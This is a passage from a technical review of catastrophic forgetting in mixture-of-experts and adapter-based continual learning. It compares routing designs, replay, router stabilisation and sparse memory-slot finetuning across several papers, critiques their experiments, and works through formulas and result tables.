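| Method | Backward transfer, 0.6B | Backward transfer, 8B |
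|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | −19.0 | −7.3 |
| Shared adapter with elastic weight consolidation | −12.3 | −7.5 |
| Shared adapter with a memory of old examples | −12.4 | −6.4 |
| Adapters with perpendicular updates | −8.1 | −5.4 |
| Four experts and one router | −11.2 | −5.5 |
| Experts and routers for each slice | −4.5 | −5.1 |

Dividing the adapter into four experts reduced forgetting in both models. Making successive updates perpendicular to each other, which requires no router, reduced it more in the small model and about equally in the large one. Similarly, in editing, projecting an update away from old keys protected dense layers too. Splitting the router's input made a large difference in the small model but only 0.4 points in the large one.

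The split design might do better because it can form many more routes than the ordinary design with four experts. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing it with an ordinary design that has almost the same number of possible routes. Eight slices with four experts each allow 4⁸ = 65,536 routes, and choosing 5 of 26 experts allows 65,780. On the small model, the design with 26 experts had a backward transfer of −9.3, so the extra routes account for about 2 of the 6.7 points that separate the split design from the one with four experts.

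Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to fewer collisions between combinations of features, since each full route in the split design handles fewer combinations. However, training changes individual experts rather than whole routes, and many routes share an expert. If routing were random, two tokens would share at least one expert 90% of the time in the split design and 69% of the time in the design with 26 experts. On average, they would share a quarter of their experts in the split design and a fifth in the other. The split design therefore does not isolate tokens better by either measure. Its benefit may come from which experts the tokens share. For example, two tokens with the same position but different subjects might share only experts that handle position. The slices may not separate features that neatly, though, since a standard transformer mixes the outputs of its attention heads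 before the feedforward layer.

The average final score also depended on the number of slices. It was 53.1 with 2 slices, 52.6 with 4, 54.5 with 8 and 56.9 with 16. These runs probably used the 8-billion-parameter model, because the score with 16 slices equals that model's main result. If so, every version with fewer than 16 slices did worse than the ordinary design with four experts, which scored 55.1.

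### Whether the router or the experts forget

A divided network can fail on an old task because the router no longer sends inputs to suitable experts, or because the experts themselves have changed. *SAME* tested for both in a model that answers questions about images and learns eight tasks in sequence. As the model learned later tasks, the router sent test inputs from the first task to a mix of experts that differed more and more from the original one. To check the experts, the researchers froze them after each new task and retrained only the router on data from the first task. This should have restored the original accuracy if only the router had changed. Accuracy stayed below the original, and the shortfall tended to grow as more tasks arrived, so the experts had changed too.

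Some of that change was only in letter case. The first task consists of multiple-choice science questions with answers such as "A". After learning the second task, whose answers are mostly lowercase, the model often wrote "a" instead, which the scoring counted as wrong. Of the answers that were right in substance, 70.6% failed only because of letter case. The score recovered after the third task, whose labels often begin with a capital, and fell again after the fifth, whose answers are mostly lowercase. The accuracy that a retrained router could restore also fell most sharply after the second and fifth tasks. Much of what looks like lost knowledge in the experts may therefore be a change of style, which a few replayed examples might correct.

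*SAME* limits the changes to experts without storing old examples. It keeps a summary of the old inputs, the matrix C, which is the average of x xᵀ over the inputs x. If training changes an expert's weights by ΔW, the expected squared change in its output on old inputs is

E‖ΔW x‖² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. Suppose the expert has two inputs and one output, and the old inputs average 4 when squared along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation. Changing the first weight by 0.1 costs 0.04, and changing the second by 0.1 costs 0.0001. The method therefore shrinks updates along directions that old inputs used heavily. It restrains the router with the same matrix, and freezes experts that matter for old tasks but contribute little to the current one.

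The average final accuracy over the eight tasks was 50.6% without these measures, 61.3% with the restrained router, 65.9% with restrained experts as well, and 66.8% with temporary freezing added. Restraining the router brought the largest gain, but it was also the first measure added, and the gains might differ if the measures were added in another order. Accuracy on the last task fell from 65.8% to 63.6%, so the network learned new material slightly less well.

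Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PASs-MoE*, studied a similar model with six LoRA experts per layer and removed the separate router. They gave expert e a score based on how strongly its own input matrix Aₑ responds to the hidden state h,

sₑ = ‖Aₑ h‖² / r

where r is the adapter's rank, and turned the scores into weights that add up to one. Routing can still change, because training changes Aₑ, but it can no longer drift independently of the experts. A further measure penalizes changes to the rows of Aₑ and columns of Bₑ that earlier tasks used most.

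On seven tasks, backward transfer was −6.6 with an ordinary learned router that blends all six experts, −4.2 when the weights came from the experts, and −2.2 with the added penalty. Scores on one task, questions about art, rose during later training, which raised these averages. The other five earlier tasks lost an average of 9.8, 7.2 and 5.1 points, respectively. Both changes reduced forgetting, which agrees with the finding in *SAME* that routers and experts each contribute to it.

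More surprisingly, hard routing caused more forgetting than a soft blend of experts. When Hou and colleagues ran only the top-scoring experts for each input, backward transfer was −15.3, more than twice as bad as with the soft blend. (Their figures for the individual tasks average −14.1, which doesn't change the overall conclusion.) Hard routing protects old knowledge only while the boundaries stay fixed, and here the router kept learning. If a boundary moves under hard routing, an old input can lose an expert completely, while in a soft blend the expert's weight only changes somewhat. This explanation is plausible but untested, and all the results come from a single random seed.

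### Replacing the router

If learned routers are a weak point, designs without one should forget less. *MoB* replaces the router with an auction in which every expert bids on each batch of training data and the lowest bidder trains on it. An expert's bid is the sum of its current loss on the batch and a measure of how much earlier knowledge it holds. On MNIST digits learned two at a time, four experts with an auction reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with 19.5% for four experts with a learned router. A network that classifies only the last two digits correctly scores about 20%, so the system with the learned router had forgotten almost everything about the earlier digits.

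*MoB* presents this as proof that routers forget, but the experiment doesn't separate the router from the experts. A score of 19.5% could equally mean that the router sent everything to one expert, which each new task then overwrote. Retraining only the router, as in *SAME*, would have distinguished the two cases. The control that assigned batches to experts at random had exactly as little forgetting as the auction (0.119 on the same measure) but reached only 46.2% accuracy, so the auction's main advantage over random assignment is that its experts learn better.

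One part of an expert's bid is its loss on the batch, which can't be calculated without the correct labels. Those labels are missing when the network is in use, and *MoB* does not explain how to choose an expert for an unlabeled image. The other part of the bid is the same for every batch until the expert next updates its record of important weights. It makes experts whose weights are rated more important less likely to receive any new data, whether or not training on that data would damage what they have learned.

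The image classifier CaRE, from Lou, Fu and Yu's *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), uses learned routers but never retrains them. For each new task, it adds an expert, a router and a small classifier to every layer, and freezes those from earlier tasks. Given a new image, each small classifier assigns probabilities to the classes of its own task. The layer then uses the routers of the two tasks whose classifiers are most certain, as measured by entropy, and each of these routers picks three experts.

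On 100 tasks with ten classes each, CaRE's final accuracy was 68.3%. When Lou and colleagues replaced its separate routers with one growing router for all tasks, accuracy fell to 44.0%. They conclude that a single router can't accommodate so many tasks, but the single-router version also lacked the small classifiers that recognize the task. Another version had no routers and used the classifiers to choose the expert directly, and it reached 62.1%. Recognizing the task with frozen classifiers may therefore account for about 18 points of the 24-point difference, and the separate routers for only about 6.

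On the same 100 tasks, SEMA, an earlier method that adds experts as needed and extends a shared router, finished at 34.0%. APER-Adapter, which uses one shared adapter and classifies images by comparing them with stored class averages, finished at 62.2%. An undivided design that hardly changes after the start can therefore retain far more than a divided one whose routing keeps changing.

*Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* traces a fault of this kind in SEMA. Experts added for later tasks took over some inputs from the first task, even though the original experts were frozen. Its remedy is a kind of replay for the router alone. For each old class, it stores the mean and variance of the hidden states that reached the router, generates artificial hidden states from them, and penalizes the difference between the old and the current routing,

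D = Σ P_old(j) log(P_old(j) / P_new(j)), summed over the experts j

where P_old(j) is zero for every expert added after the class. If the old weights were 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the current ones are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.37. For hidden states of 768 numbers, this takes 1,536 stored numbers per class and layer, and no old images. The method improved accuracy on all four test collections. It also shows that a trainer can keep old boundaries in place with much less stored data than full replay needs, as long as the experts behind those boundaries stay frozen.

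### Separate adapters or stored examples

*SAME* and Hou et al. also tested replay on a single adapter, which allows a rough comparison between storing old examples and dividing the adapter. The table gives average final scores on three series of image tasks. The "stabilized" column gives the scores for each paper's full method.

| Series of tasks | One adapter | One adapter with replay | Several experts, no replay | Several experts, stabilized |
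|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCIT, six tasks | 37.9 | 61.2 | 52.1 | 67.1 |
| TriGap, ten tasks | 37.2 | 39.1 | 44.5 | 46.5 |
| MLLM-CTBench, seven tasks | 28.2 | 42.1 | 43.4 | 48.5 |

Dividing the adapter worked at least as well as replay on two of the three series, but clearly worse on UCIT. With extra measures against drift, the divided adapters did better than replay on all three. This is the best evidence so far that separate parts can replace some stored data. However, the protection depends on those extra measures, which work by limiting parameter changes, and that is also possible in an undivided adapter.

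The comparison also doesn't show how much replay a divided network needs, because only the single adapter used replay. Adding replay to the divided adapters could bring a large further gain or almost none. In the language models that Chu and colleagues trained, adding replay brought a large gain.

### Updating only the slots that new data uses

Experts are coarse parts of a network, and any sizable new text activates all of them. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses much smaller parts. It replaces a feedforward layer with a memory layer, a very large pool of slots that each hold a key and a value. A token's hidden state selects the few slots whose keys match it best, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of their values. Each slot is like an expert that always contributes the same vector.

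Training every slot that the new data touches would still change many that old text relies on, such as those for common grammar. The method therefore ranks the slots by a rule borrowed from document search, where it picks out words that are typical of one document,

score(i) = (c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)) × log((N + 1) / (n(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is how often the new batch uses slot i, the sum runs over all slots, N is the number of reference batches of general text, and n(i) is how many of those batches use slot i. With 999 reference batches, a slot that takes 5% of the new batch's accesses but appears in every reference batch scores zero, because log(1,000/1,000) is zero. A slot that takes 2% but appears in nine reference batches scores 0.02 × log(100), or about 0.09. Training then updates only the slots with the highest scores and leaves everything else frozen.

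Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts, then tested it on Natural Questions, a standard set of general questions. Its F1 score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the parameters, by 71% with LoRA, and by only 11% when they trained just the selected slots. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods. The difference is much larger than the one Chu and colleagues found between dense and MoE models, although the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

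Under the 2023 idea, training would update whatever part of a fast feedforward or MoE layer the input reaches. The selection rule improves on this by skipping any part that old text also needs. The trainer has to run old text through the model once and keep one count per slot, but then needs no old examples to choose what to update. The counts measure use rather than importance, so a slot that general text rarely uses could still hold the only copy of an uncommon fact, and losing it would barely change the score on a test of general questions.
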